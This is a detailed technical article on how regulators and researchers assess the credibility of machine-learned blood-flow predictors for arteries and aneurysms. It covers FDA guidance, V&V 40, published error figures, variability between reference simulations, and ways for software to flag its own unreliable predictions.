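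Pathmanathan's slides describe the judgement of adequacy as subjective. This subjectivity is the framework's weak point, because two competent reviewers could disagree about the same table. The judgement can still support a limited finding of credibility. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* used V&V 40 and an FDA draft and concluded that its wear model was credible for uses of low to medium risk, in one mode of testing. Pathmanathan also acknowledges a need for stricter standards for particular fields and devices, which would leave less room for disagreement.

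### Which parts of a learned predictor does the guidance cover?

The 2023 guidance applies to models based on first principles, meaning physical or biological mechanisms. It does not apply to stand-alone machine learning, according to the agency's page on its *Credibility of Computational Models Program*. In hybrid models, which combine the two, it covers only the first-principles components.

In the slides, Pathmanathan counts both physics-informed networks and networks trained on the results of a physics-based model as hybrids, so most of the designs described at the start would be hybrids. In the circuit model of Rubio, Darve and Marsden, the circuit equations are in scope, but the small networks that set the resistances are not. For a graph network trained on CFD, the solver that made the training data is presumably in scope, although it never runs for a patient. DeepVessel FFR could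 be entirely out of scope if Keya trained it directly on pressure-wire measurements.

When someone at the webinar asked how to assess a mixture, Pathmanathan advised separating the two parts as far as possible, applying the guidance to the physics and the FDA's other resources to the rest, and talking to the agency early. This is workable for the circuit model, where an engineer can inspect each resistance, but it helps less with a network that imitates a solver. Even if the solver is excellent and the network is well built by the usual standards of machine learning, the network may misrepresent the solver for certain artery shapes, and assessing each part separately could miss that error.

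The industry association AdvaMed objected to the draft for a related reason. According to RAPS, it thinks the FDA should consider models by context, not by type. This is right for the first three steps, since the comparison of the two hospitals did not depend on how the predictor worked. The FDA has proposed much the same steps for AI models that support decisions about drugs. According to the Digital Medicine Society, that framework has seven steps, starts from the question of interest and the context of use, and combines model influence with decision consequence. The difficulty with learned models starts at the fourth step, with the evidence.

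### What replaces mesh refinement?

In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to how the two kinds of model are built. Conventional simulation is deductive, because its equations derive from conservation laws. Machine learning is inductive, because it finds relationships in data, and these may not be causal. The paper keeps the V&V structure and adapts it in 16 recommendations. The two on verification are to test the code on idealised problems and to test the accuracy of solutions on realistic benchmarks.

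A correct answer to an idealised problem is weaker evidence about a network than about a solver. A solver uses the same code for a straight pipe and a diseased aorta, so a correct answer in the pipe is evidence about the aorta. A network trained only on diseased aortas may get the pipe wrong and the aortas right, while a network that gets the pipe right may only have learned to handle pipes. The test is still useful because it catches blunders such as a mix-up of units, but a correct answer for one shape does not show that the network will be right for another.

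Calculation verification has no direct equivalent for a learned model. A network's arithmetic is nearly exact, so its error comes from what it has learned, and an engineer can't make that error shrink at a known rate by halving a cell width. As partial substitutes, developers can train the network on 50, 100 and then 200 patients to see whether the error on unseen patients is still falling, or retrain it from different random starting points to see how much the answers vary. These checks are useful, but they mostly describe the average unseen patient, and no theorem guarantees that the error will keep falling as patients are added. Mesh refinement estimates the error for the specific patient being simulated, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

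Software can check predictions for individual patients against physical laws. If the predictor returns a full flow field in a rigid vessel, the software can compare the total blood entering and leaving. A large mismatch proves that something is wrong, but a close match proves little, because a flow can conserve mass and still have the wrong pressure. This check isn't possible for a network that returns only pressure and wall shear stress along a centreline, like the one Yevtushenko and colleagues built, because its output contains no flows to compare.

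The solver that generates the training data still needs ordinary mesh refinement. A team that runs hundreds of simulations will be tempted to use a coarse mesh to save time. If the team used the mesh that gave 24 mmHg in the earlier example, the network would learn to predict 24 mmHg where the equations give 20.

Two other FDA categories of evidence are much less useful for a neural network. A good fit to calibration data can sometimes support a physics-based model, but a large network will almost always fit its training data, so a low training error is very weak evidence. Plausibility evidence, which justifies a model's equations and assumptions, is limited when the model has no equations.

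### Agreement with the reference solver

Most papers on learned predictors report how closely the network matches the solver on simulated patients held back from training. Developers often call these patients a "validation set", but in the sense of V&V 40 the comparison is closer to verification, because it includes no measurements from real patients. It shows how well the network reproduces the solver's results on vessels like those in the test, which is valuable to a company whose solver already has good clinical evidence.

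Comparing the network with the solver cannot reveal an error that they share. Suppose the true pressure loss across a narrowing is 15 mmHg, nearly all of it from eddies, and the assumed flow rate is 20 per cent too low. The loss from eddies grows with the square of the flow, so the solver returns about 0.8 × 0.8 × 15 = 9.6 mmHg. A network that reproduces the solver perfectly returns the same value, and the second hospital sends the patient home because of this underestimate.

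The average can also hide errors in the place that matters. For example, a network that predicts wall shear stress over an aneurysm might be wrong by 2 per cent on 98 per cent of the surface and by 60 per cent on the rest. Its average error is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 60, or about 3.2 per cent, which would look excellent in a paper. But if the small patch is where the blood strikes the wall, and the network underestimates the stress there, a true peak of 20 pascals appears as 8. Networks tend to flatten peaks in this way because training usually rewards a low average error, and a small patch contributes little to the average.

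The same thing happens across patients, where one disastrous result in fifty barely changes the mean. A maker should therefore report the worst cases and the errors in the quantity that the doctor will use. Choosing that quantity is one of the first recommendations from Jakeman and colleagues, who also recommend comparing the model with alternatives. For pressure loss, the obvious alternative is the formula that cardiologists already apply to ultrasound, in which the loss in mmHg is roughly four times the square of the blood's speed in metres per second. A network should be included in the report only if it is more accurate than this formula.

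A learned model and a solver differ most in applicability. The equations of flow hold even in a vessel that has never been simulated, so an engineer can argue from physics that a solver will work there, provided its inputs are right. A network's predictions rest only on its training examples. The October 2026 paper *Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling* states that, for the aorta, accuracy on new patients depends strongly on how varied the training data are, and that small details of shape and each patient's boundary conditions strongly affect the flow. Planning a repair is a hard case because the surgeon needs to know how blood will flow after the operation. If the network has learned only from unrepaired aortas, all such predictions fall outside its training data.

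Jakeman and colleagues propose that developers write down the conditions for verification, calibration, validation and actual use separately, then examine the gaps between them. They observe that supporting data usually become scarcer as the conditions approach actual use. The FDA's programme page reports a similar shortage of good human data and a lack of test problems for checking code. Both shortages affect solvers as well as networks.

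### What fills the gap

The FDA's main document for the machine-learning part is its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which was still a draft in early December 2026. The agency had put it on the B-list of the *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, for documents it finishes if resources permit, and later moved it to the top-priority list that Taylor reported.

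Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, has said that makers must train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in those patients, MedTech Dive reported in April 2026. The draft also covers monitoring after sale, because a model can become less accurate over time. According to RAPS, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association complained that it concentrates on complex devices and treats every AI product alike. The draft is for AI devices of all kinds, so it does not specify how much credit a flow-predicting network should get for matching a well-tested solver.

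The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2025), notes that the draft builds on earlier, less formal recommendations on good machine learning practice. The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published ten such principles in 2021. Two of them are stricter for flow predictors than they may seem:

- Training and test data must be independent. Developers often simulate several flow rates for each patient, as Yevtushenko and colleagues did. If they then divide the simulations at random, the same aorta can land on both sides and the test becomes too easy. They have to divide by patient, and keep any artificially reshaped copies of an aorta with the original.
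- Reference data should come from the best available methods. For FFR that means the pressure wire, so a CFD result is second best however fine its mesh.

ASME is working on a closer counterpart to V&V 40. Its VVUQ 70 subcommittee has shifted its priorities towards a credibility framework for machine-learned models, according to the conference abstract *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. The first difficulty the abstract describes is making one framework suit the many fields that use such models. ASME's *Committee Meetings Schedule* lists a session for the subcommittee in May 2026, so the work was presumably still going on then. A framework limited to networks that replace solvers would be easier to write and, for blood flow, more useful.

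Until a single document covers learned simulators, a maker has to assemble its case from several. It can use the 2023 guidance to define the question, the context of use and the risk, apply V&V 40 in full to the reference solver, and use the AI draft and the 2021 principles for the network. It also has to test how closely the network matches the solver, both in the worst cases and on the quantity the doctor will use. If the simulator's result is the deciding input to a clinical decision, the maker has to compare the final product with patient data, because only that test includes every error at once.

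### Does the right number help the patient?

V&V 40 is mainly about whether a model predicts its quantity correctly. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, addressed the medical question of whether that quantity is worth knowing. Its 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software calls for almost the same three kinds of evidence as the MDCG's European guidance: valid clinical association, analytical validation (which the MDCG calls technical performance) and clinical validation (clinical performance).

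For the aortic predictor, a comparison with catheter readings counts as analytical validation if the maker reports the error in mmHg. It comes closer to clinical validation if the maker reports how many patients the predictor correctly places above or below 10 mmHg.

The FDA adopted the forum's document as guidance in 2017 and withdrew it on 7 January 2026, a day after it revised its policies on decision support and wellness products. Sheppard Mullin, in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), treats the withdrawal as part of a deregulatory push. The forum's version still exists, and a company that sells in Europe has to supply the three kinds of evidence anyway. Little changes for coronary products in the United States, because the special controls are binding and still require a comparison with a clinically acceptable method.

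The loss of the guidance matters more for a new type of device that has no special controls yet, such as a rupture predictor. The withdrawn guidance directly addressed whether the software's output had a valid link to the disease. Only one of V&V 40's 13 factors, the relevance of the model's quantities to the context of use, comes close to that question, and an engineer could easily give it only one sentence.

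## How accurate are learned flow predictors, and compared with what?

Published errors for learned flow predictors are often below 5 per cent. Almost all of these errors measure the difference between a network's predictions and a simulation's results, usually on vessels much like those in the training data. The errors can be several times larger on less similar vessels, and expert teams' simulations of the same aneurysm differ by much more than 5 per cent.

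The size of a reported error also depends on the metric used. The relative L2 error compares the overall size of the errors with the overall size of the true values. The normalised mean absolute error divides the average error by one fixed number, often the highest value in the vessel, so it is usually smaller. *Graph and Geometric Deep Learning for Intracranial Aneurysm Geometry and Hemodynamics*, a systematic review by Arend, Peroni and colleagues (2026), describes a network that Sheng and colleagues built for brain aneurysms. The same velocity predictions had a normalised error of 4.05 per cent and a relative L2 error of 19.2 per cent.

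### Tests on familiar vessels

Kang, Liu and Duan (2026), in *A point-based residual kolmogorov—arnold network for hemodynamic parameter prediction*, trained a network on 400 brain-aneurysm shapes and tested it on another 100. The reference data came from OpenFOAM, an open-source solver, at eight steady inflow rates per shape. Each simulation took between 45 minutes and two hours on 24 processor cores, while the trained network takes less than a second. The network's relative L2 error was 4.6 per cent for pressure and 9 to 11 per cent for the components of velocity. Among 20 randomly chosen test cases, the pressure error ranged from 1.1 to 12.1 per cent. All 500 shapes are synthetic variants of real patients' anatomy, so a test shape may closely resemble one in the training set.

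The team also withheld the highest inflow rates from training, and the pressure error at those rates was 5.6 per cent. That is encouraging, but the highest withheld rate was only 14 per cent above the highest training rate, and exercise raises blood flow by far more than that in many arteries.

Predicting a whole heartbeat is harder than predicting steady flow. Kang and colleagues trained a second version on 48 pulsating cases and tested it on two. The velocity error was 1.16 per cent when the network started each step from the solver's own flow field, but 6.89 per cent when it continued from its own predictions through the heartbeat. Only the larger figure is relevant to clinical use, where there would be no solver to correct the network at each step.

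A physics-informed network has a similar problem with its inputs. Cruz-González, Deplano and Ghattas (2026), in *Learning Unsteady Aneurysm Hemodynamics with Physics-Informed DeepONets*, simulated one idealised abdominal aortic aneurysm with 15 inflow curves and kept three for testing. The velocity error was 3.4 per cent and the pressure error 4.3 per cent. The network ran about 36 times faster than the solver, which took some 12 hours for the final heartbeat, mostly to write results to disk. But the network also needs the velocities at the start of the heartbeat, which the team took from the simulation it is meant to replace. A simpler design that received only the inflow curve had a velocity error of 27.6 per cent. Because the study used only one aneurysm shape, it did not test accuracy on new patients.

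Rubio and colleagues tested their hybrid model on the anatomies of 10 real aortas, 17 real aortas with the leg arteries attached, and 5 real trees of lung arteries. In each of five trials, they set aside a tenth of the anatomies and trained on the rest. They measured the largest error in inlet pressure during the heartbeat, and compared the hybrid with a conventional circuit model that uses textbook formulas for its resistances.

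| Vessels | Conventional circuit model | Hybrid with learned resistances |
|---|---|---|
| Aorta | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| Aorta and leg arteries | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| Lung arteries | 30.4% | 7.9% |

The hybrid clearly improves on the simple alternative, but expressing its error as a percentage of total pressure makes the error look small. If the peak pressure in an aorta is 120 mmHg, an error of 2.6 per cent is about 3 mmHg, which is substantial when doctors are judging a loss of 10 or 20 mmHg across a narrowing. The result for lung arteries is based on five patients, and the team chose between designs by comparing their errors in these same trials. Without either of two refinements, the error was about 17 per cent, so 7.9 per cent may be optimistic.

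The chosen design also omits a term for losses that grow with the square of flow. Including that term made little difference within each group of vessels, but it raised the average error to 59.5 per cent when the team trained the model on all three groups together. Eddies beyond a tight narrowing cause this kind of loss, so the model would probably underestimate the loss there at flows above those in its training data.

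### What an average hides

An average error is least informative when the clinician cares about a small patch of wall. Suh, Huh and Lee (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based surrogate modeling of hemodynamic indicators in abdominal aortic aneurysms*, used CT scans of 101 patients from one Korean hospital, with 53 for training, 24 for validation and 24 for testing. Their network receives images of the aneurysm from 12 angles, coloured by how sharply the wall curves, and produces matching images of the wall shear stress. The reference solver was Ansys Fluent, a commercial program. They simulated all 101 patients with the same inflow and outlet pressure, and acknowledge that the network therefore captures each patient's anatomy but not their blood flow.

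For shear stress averaged over the heartbeat, the normalised error was 1.3 per cent and the R² was 0.80, so the predictions account for about 80 per cent of the variation between points. The R² was only 0.29 for the oscillatory shear index, which measures how much the friction on the wall changes direction during a heartbeat. The paper attributes this to the wall's curvature being fixed, which means it does not determine those changes in direction.

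The 1.3 per cent error is relative to the highest shear stress in the vessel. If that peak is 10 pascals, the error is 0.13 pascals, about a third of the 0.4 pascals below which the team counts shear stress as abnormally low. The normalised error for relative residence time, an estimate of how long blood lingers near the wall, was 0.02 per cent, but its R² was 0.35. Relative residence time becomes enormous where shear stress is close to zero, and Suh and colleagues point out that dividing by so large a maximum makes any error look negligible.

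The network did much worse at finding the low-shear patches themselves. They covered about 1 per cent of the wall, and the network found a fifth of them. Per 1,000 points on the wall, it would flag two of the roughly 10 low-shear points and one normal point. Suh and colleagues argue that the network still ranks points well. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.98, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, so a looser cut-off would find more of the low-shear wall. But low-shear points are so rare that a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the normal wall would flag about 50 normal points per 1,000, for at most 10 real ones.

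Errors also differ between parts of the same vessel. Arend and colleagues review a study by Lannelongue and colleagues in which a graph network's velocity error after 50 steps was 4.7 mm/s in the artery feeding the aneurysm, 8.4 mm/s at the aneurysm's neck and 11.9 mm/s in the bulge. Blood usually moves more slowly in the bulge than in the artery, so the errors differ even more as a proportion of blood speed.

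### Unfamiliar anatomy

Garnier and colleagues trained their graph network first on 101 semi-synthetic cases, made by attaching real aneurysm bulges to a standard curved artery, and then on 13 complete patient anatomies with several inflow curves. They report an accuracy of up to 99 per cent on ten held-back semi-synthetic shapes. On a harder test, the five aneurysms from an international comparison of simulation methods called MATCH, they report above 93 per cent.

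Those percentages don't apply to shear stress. In one of the five aneurysms, the reference solver gave an average of 3.34 pascals over the bulge and the network was off by 1.17, or 35 per cent. In the other four, the solver's average was 0.29 pascals and the network's typical error was 0.11, or 38 per cent. The team trained the network on velocity alone, then calculated shear stress from the predicted velocities next to the wall, where small errors matter most. The network also tended to underestimate the peaks.

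Errors of this size can change a patient's risk category. The team's risk scores from the solver and the network never differed by more than 0.25 points, but in two of the five aneurysms the network's score was moderate and the solver's was low. The team suggests that one of these two higher scores reveals a danger that the standard PHASES score misses. Because the solver also rated that aneurysm low, the network's error is a more likely explanation. The test is also narrower than five aneurysms would suggest, because all of them belonged to one woman (Voß, Beuing and colleagues, 2019, *Multiple Aneurysms AnaTomy CHallenge 2018 (MATCH)*).

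Sheng and colleagues trained a flow predictor on 984 synthetic aneurysms and then tested it on five patient shapes. The normalised error rose from 4.05 to 19.1 per cent, and the relative L2 error from 19.2 to 62.4 per cent. Further training on four of the patient shapes, with the fifth kept for testing, reduced the errors to 10.8 and 37.0 per cent. *Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling* describes a similar limit for aortas, where patients' vessels fell outside the family of synthetic shapes used for training. It proposes adding real anatomies to the family as they become available.

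### A ladder of evidence

Arend and colleagues searched four databases up to 29 July 2026 and found twelve studies that applied graph networks or related methods to brain aneurysms. Seven of them classify aneurysms, for example as ruptured or unruptured. The other five predict blood flow in place of a solver. The review sorts all twelve into four stages:

1. The developers tested the model only on internal data, such as cases held back from the same data set.
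2. They also tested its robustness, using inflow curves or shapes that they had deliberately kept out of training.
3. They tested it on an independent group of patients or data set that played no part in development.
4. They showed an effect on doctors' decisions or on an outcome that matters to patients.

Five studies are at stage 1, four at stage 2, two at stage 3 and one at stage 4. All five flow predictors are at stage 1 or 2. Their developers compared them with simulations, and none linked predicted flow to whether an aneurysm later ruptured, grew or stayed stable. The closest evidence of such a link comes from the coronary arteries, where a network trained on more than a thousand real vessels reproduced simulated shear stress closely enough to preserve its statistical association with heart attacks.

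The three studies at stages 3 and 4 all tested classifiers, with mixed results on new patients. One classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on a second database. Another kept an AUC of 0.94 on 57 aneurysms from four new hospitals, which suggests that good performance can carry over to other hospitals. No study in the review tested a flow predictor in a comparable way.

By the same definitions, the studies by Suh and by Rubio belong at stage 1, and those by Kang and by Cruz-González at stage 2. Garnier's is harder to place because MATCH is an independent data set, which could qualify for stage 3, but it covers only one patient and the reference was still the team's own solver. The stages are based on how independent the test data are, so a flow predictor could reach stage 3 without anyone comparing it with a measurement. Arend and colleagues devised the stages after collecting the studies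 and describe them as a way of organising the evidence.

### How much do the reference simulations disagree?

The developers of all these predictors treated their solver's output as the truth. International comparisons have repeatedly tested how much that output depends on who runs the simulation. *Real-World Variability in the Prediction of Intracranial Aneurysm Wall Shear Stress* (Valen-Sendstad, Bergersen and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2015 comparison, which gave teams the most freedom. The organisers sent out scans of five brain aneurysms, and 26 teams chose their own outlines, inflow, blood properties and solvers. In another comparison, MATCH, 26 groups outlined the same aneurysms, and the organisers then ran 73 simulations with identical settings to isolate the effect of the outline.

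| Comparison | What the teams received | Spread of the results |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, one giant aneurysm | Outline, inflow and blood properties | Peak pressure drops within 8%, but the jet into the aneurysm varied widely |
| 2013, second phase, two aneurysms | Outline, inflow and blood properties | Velocities within about 20% for most teams |
| 2015, five aneurysms | Scans only | Average shear stress in the bulge varied by up to 56% |
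| 2018 (MATCH), five aneurysms | Scans only, with all simulations run by the organisers | Standard deviation of average shear stress in the bulge 28–51% |

Valen-Sendstad and colleagues calculated the 56 per cent by dividing the gap between the upper and lower quartiles by their sum. In the worst case, a team at the upper quartile reported about 3.5 times as much shear stress as a team at the lower quartile. The peak shear stress and the area of low shear stress varied even more. Teams agreed only modestly on which of the five aneurysms had the highest or lowest shear stress, and greater experience did not significantly reduce the variation. Dividing each result by the shear stress in the feeding artery brought the spread below 30 per cent, presumably because an error in flow or viscosity affects both numbers and largely cancels.

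Two of the sources cover the same five aneurysms, so their results can be compared directly. In the simulations by Voß and colleagues, the median shear stress in the bulge ranged from 1.64 pascals in one aneurysm to 12.82 in another. Garnier's reference solver gave an average of 0.29 pascals for four of them and 3.34 for the fifth. Even the lowest median from Voß and colleagues is more than five times Garnier's 0.29. The teams assumed different inflows and treated the blood's viscosity differently, which probably explains much of the gap. So a network could match one reference perfectly and still be far from the other.

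### An error budget for a straight tube

The formulas for steady flow in a straight tube show why outlines matter so much. With viscosity μ, flow Q and radius r as before, the wall shear stress is 4μQ/πr³ and the pressure loss over a length L is 8μLQ/πr⁴. The feeding arteries in MATCH had a typical radius of about 1.2 mm and a flow of about 2 cm³/s. At a viscosity of 0.004 Pa·s, these values give a wall shear stress of 5.9 Pa and a pressure loss of 1.47 mmHg over 2 cm.

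If someone outlines the artery 10 per cent too narrow, at 1.08 mm, and keeps the flow the same, the calculated shear stress rises by a factor of 1/0.9³ = 1.37, to 8.1 pascals. The calculated pressure loss rises by a factor of 1/0.9⁴ = 1.52, to 2.25 mmHg. A network that matches the solver to within 5 per cent would give a shear stress between 7.7 and 8.5 pascals, and even the lower figure is well above the true value.

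An error of 10 per cent in radius is realistic for a brain artery. The outlines in MATCH differed by a standard deviation of 0.13 mm in radius, which is less than half the width of a scan voxel and about 11 per cent of a 1.2 mm radius. For small errors, the percentage error in shear stress is roughly three times that in radius, and the error in pressure loss roughly four times. The table also includes an assumed 15 per cent uncertainty in flow. It includes 7 per cent for viscosity because the teams in 2015 mostly used either 0.0035 or 0.004 pascal-seconds. It treats the errors as independent, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares.

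| Source of error | Shear stress | Pressure loss |
|---|---|---|
| Radius, 11% | 33% | 44% |
| Flow, 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Viscosity, 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Total with a perfect network | 37% | 47% |
| Total with a network error of 5% | 37% | 47% |
| Total with a network error of 35% | 51% | 59% |

A network error of 5 per cent adds almost nothing to the total error, so reducing it to 2 per cent would bring no practical benefit until the outlines improve. Garnier and colleagues found a network error of about 35 per cent for average shear stress on unfamiliar anatomy, which is as large as the error from the outline.

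The tube is a crude model of an aneurysm, but its 33 per cent lies within the 28 to 51 per cent that the MATCH simulations gave for the bulge. The budget assumes a fixed flow, which is appropriate when a doctor has measured it. Many engineers have no measurement and scale the flow to the vessel instead. Ten of the 26 teams in 2015 assumed the same velocity in every artery. Under that assumption, an outline 10 per cent too narrow lowers the flow by 19 per cent, so the shear stress rises by only 11 per cent.

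Errors in the vessel outline matter less in larger vessels. In Suh's CT scans a pixel is 0.785 mm wide, so an error of half a pixel is about 4 per cent of the radius of an aorta 2 cm across and changes the shear stress by about 12 per cent. The network's own error also matters more when a doctor compares two options for one patient. Both predictions start from the same outline and flow, so errors in those partly cancel, but the network's error may differ between the options.

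### What would a fair test set contain?

A fair test set would consist of far more than five real patients, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. If a predictor makes no serious error in five patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 60 patients and no serious error, the upper limit falls to about 5 per cent. The set should include enough small, irregular and multiple aneurysms to report results for each group separately. If the predictor is meant for treated vessels, the set also needs patients with implants. Arend and colleagues found no flow predictor trained on an aneurysm containing a device.

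Developers should test the network on each scan with the patient's own measured flow, and with higher and lower flows to represent exercise and rest. Several people should outline each scan independently. Developers could then see whether the network's error is small compared with the differences between outlines, and whether the network exaggerates those differences. They should report the worst cases. They should also run a simpler method on the same test, as Rubio's study did with the conventional circuit model.

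The best reference depends on the quantity being predicted. Pressure can be measured with a catheter or wire, as Keya did to validate DeepVessel FFR. Shear stress is harder to check because flow-sensitive MRI is too coarse near the wall to show which simulation is right. The fairest available test for shear stress is probably whether the network's prediction falls within the range that several competent teams get from the same scan.

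Such a set does not yet exist for the aorta. *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow* (2026) used only five test patients, and its authors know of no substantially larger public collection that combines aortic shapes, simulated velocities and documented boundary conditions. For brain aneurysms, some of the material is already available. The organisers of the 2015 comparison published the teams' outlines, velocities and shear stresses, so a developer could run a new network on those five aneurysms and compare its results with the 28 submissions.

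## Can the software tell when its own prediction is unreliable?

A learned flow predictor can flag some of its own bad predictions. Automatic checks can catch a blurred scan or an unusual vessel. They are weakest when someone supplies the wrong vessel outline or flow rate, because the network can then return a flow that is physically possible but isn't the patient's.

### The scan and the outline

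The first check happens before any prediction, when companies that sell CT-derived FFR refuse scans that are too poor to analyse. *Determinants of Rejection Rate* (Pontone, Weir-McCall and colleagues, 2019) found that 2.9 per cent of scans were refused in a research registry and 8.4 per cent in routine practice. The registry had 2,778 patients and the routine group 10,416 cases from 76 centres, according to AuntMinnie's *Why are some CCTA scans ineligible for FFR-CT analysis?* Movement blurred the image in about four out of five refused scans, and a fast heartbeat or thick image slices made refusal more likely.

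The review *CT-derived Fractional Flow Reserve* reports that NXT, the main trial of HeartFlow's software, excluded about 12 per cent of its subjects. NXT's accuracy figures therefore describe only the patients whose scans were accepted. A sub-study of another trial, PROMISE, excluded 33 per cent of its scans, but those scans had not been taken with FFR in mind.

A sharp scan can still yield a wrong outline. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes a test in which software repeatedly alters the image in small ways that shouldn't matter, outlines each version and compares the results. The outlines tend to differ at edges and thin structures, where errors in tracing vessels are common. In small arteries the outline can be the largest source of error, so it may be the best place to look for such differences. A maker could run the flow network on every version of the outline and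 show the doctor the range of predictions.

### Unfamiliar shapes

The software can also measure how far a vessel's shape is from those in the training data. *Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling* describes every aorta as a set of displacements from one reference aorta, then scores an aorta by its average distance from all the training shapes. The team used this score to choose which aortas to simulate next, but a hospital could use it to reject predictions for patients whose score exceeds a limit.

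The same study shows why such a limit is necessary. The network's median velocity error was 2 per cent on 100 aortas similar to those it was trained on. It rose to 69 per cent on aortas with a narrowing called coarctation, and to 183 per cent on aortas from a public collection, the Vascular Model Repository. Predicting zero velocity everywhere would give an error of 100 per cent, so the network's typical prediction for the public collection was less accurate than that.

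A distance limit might not catch both groups. On a two-dimensional map of the shapes, the Repository aortas lay far from the training data, while the coarctation cases clustered in a few areas. Such maps distort distances, but this one suggests that a fairly ordinary-looking shape can still produce a large error. False alarms are also likely, because where the inlet and outlets are cut affects how well the software can match an outside aorta to the reference. A careless cut could make a normal aorta look unusual.

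As another precaution, the circuit model from Rubio and colleagues adjusts any resistance a network proposes outside the range in the training data, moving it to the edge of that range. This prevents absurd results, but it also hides a warning sign because the adjusted value looks ordinary. The software would be more informative if it also reported how many values it had moved.

### Several models and the flow equations

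Developers can train, say, five networks from different random starting points and have the software treat a wide spread in their predictions as a warning. Dropout, which needs less computation, switches off random parts of one network and repeats the prediction. Both methods miss errors common to all the predictions, such as those learned from a solver whose mesh was too coarse.

The software can also check its prediction against the laws of flow. It can compare the amounts of blood entering and leaving, and it can put the predicted velocities and pressures into the Navier–Stokes equations and measure the residual, the amount by which the equations fail to balance.

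Rygiel, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation*, compared three signals with a network's true error on 1,000 synthetic branching coronary arteries. The signals were the artery's distance from other shapes, the disagreement between the network's predictions under dropout, and the violation of the flow equations. Violation of the equations tracked the error best, even though the team had to leave pressure out of the calculation because the network predicted only velocity. Every artery had the same boundary conditions, so the study didn't test whether the signal works when they vary.

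The aortic study also found that large residuals accompanied large errors on familiar shapes. But its network predicts velocity at a single instant, so the team had to take the pressure and the rate of change of velocity from the reference solver to compute the residuals. A hospital would have those values for a new patient only if it had already run the simulation. According to the paper, a network that predicts both pressure and velocity over the whole heartbeat would avoid this problem.

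Some physical checks can't reveal an unreliable prediction because the model is built to pass them. The circuit model of Rubio and colleagues, for example, conserves mass by construction, so its mass balance is correct even when its predictions are wrong.

### Why a small residual can hide a wrong answer

The residual shows whether a predicted flow is possible in a given vessel, but not whether it is the patient's actual flow, because many flows are possible in the same vessel.

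A prediction can satisfy the flow equations exactly and still be wrong, because in a straight tube steady flow at any rate satisfies them. In the brain artery from the earlier error budget, pressure falls by 1.47 mmHg over 2 cm at a flow of 2 cubic centimetres a second. If the patient's true flow is 3, the true pressure drop is 2.2 mmHg. A prediction based on a flow of 2 is then a third too low, yet its residual is zero. The residual also misses errors in the vessel outline, because the software checks the equations only inside the vessel as drawn.

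A prediction of motionless blood at uniform pressure also has a residual of zero, and breaks only the condition at the inlet. If the software doesn't divide the mass error by the speed of the blood, a network that halves every velocity also halves its mass error, so its score improves as its prediction gets worse. A sensible check would therefore scale the residual and confirm that the predicted inflow matches the assumed one, though it couldn't confirm that the assumed inflow is correct.

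Some networks never receive a flow rate. *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow* argues that such a network cannot work out blood speed from the vessel's shape alone, although it can get the direction right by following the vessel's axis. The paper proposes retraining the network with different inputs removed to find out which ones it depends on. Suh and colleagues limit their aneurysm network to the fixed boundary conditions used in training, and it would be unable to flag a patient whose flow was twice as high.

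Models of stress within the aneurysm wall have the same weakness. In *Credibility Assessment of the Patient-Specific Modeling of the Aneurysmal Ascending Thoracic Aorta*, the highest stress depended mainly on peak blood pressure (an effect of 31.5 to 47.2%) and wall thickness (27.4 to 53.5%). A model can satisfy its equations exactly even when either input is a guess.

Makers who follow the Japanese criteria already vary uncertain inputs during testing. The best way to handle this uncertainty is to vary the inputs for each patient as well and report the range of predictions. With a fast network, a hundred predictions at different flow rates might take a couple of minutes.

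### A band around the answer

Some models estimate their own error range, and it can be much too narrow. *PUNCH* (Thakur, Roper and colleagues, 2026) estimates coronary flow reserve, the ratio of maximum blood flow to blood flow at rest, by fitting a physics-informed network to each patient's X-ray film. The network gives 100 slightly different answers, and the software calculates a 95 per cent interval from them. On 1,000 synthetic cases, the interval contained the true value only 67 per cent of the time at the setting the team chose for patients. Other settings in the main comparison reached up to 87 per cent, but with larger average errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals at the chosen setting would have to be about twice as wide to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time.

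Thakur and colleagues report a correlation of 0.997 between the stated uncertainty and the actual error. That is suspiciously high, because individual errors would vary by chance even if the uncertainty estimates were perfect. In 20 patients, the software's estimates were on average 0.31 below the catheter measurements, and half were within 20 per cent of them. The uncertainty intervals were narrower than the variation between repeated catheter measurements. The team takes this as a sign of precision, but the software could also be overconfident. Several team members work for a company that is developing AI for heart care.

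In *Bayesian finite element regression for vascular flow reconstruction with quantified uncertainty* (2026), the 95 per cent uncertainty bands for reconstructed flow in an aorta were slightly too wide, which is safer than too narrow. The regions of high uncertainty generally coincided with the regions of large error.

Conformal prediction is a way of correcting such bands using past errors. For a predictor of pressure loss across a narrowed aorta, it could work like this:

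1. The developers train the network and freeze it.
2. They find 99 patients who played no part in the training and who have catheter measurements, and record the size of the network's error for each.
3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 6 mmHg.
4. For every new patient, the software reports its prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg.

A predicted loss of 25 mmHg has a band of 19 to 31, which is clearly above the 10 mmHg threshold, but if the prediction is 14, the band is 8 to 20 and the true loss could be on either side of the threshold.

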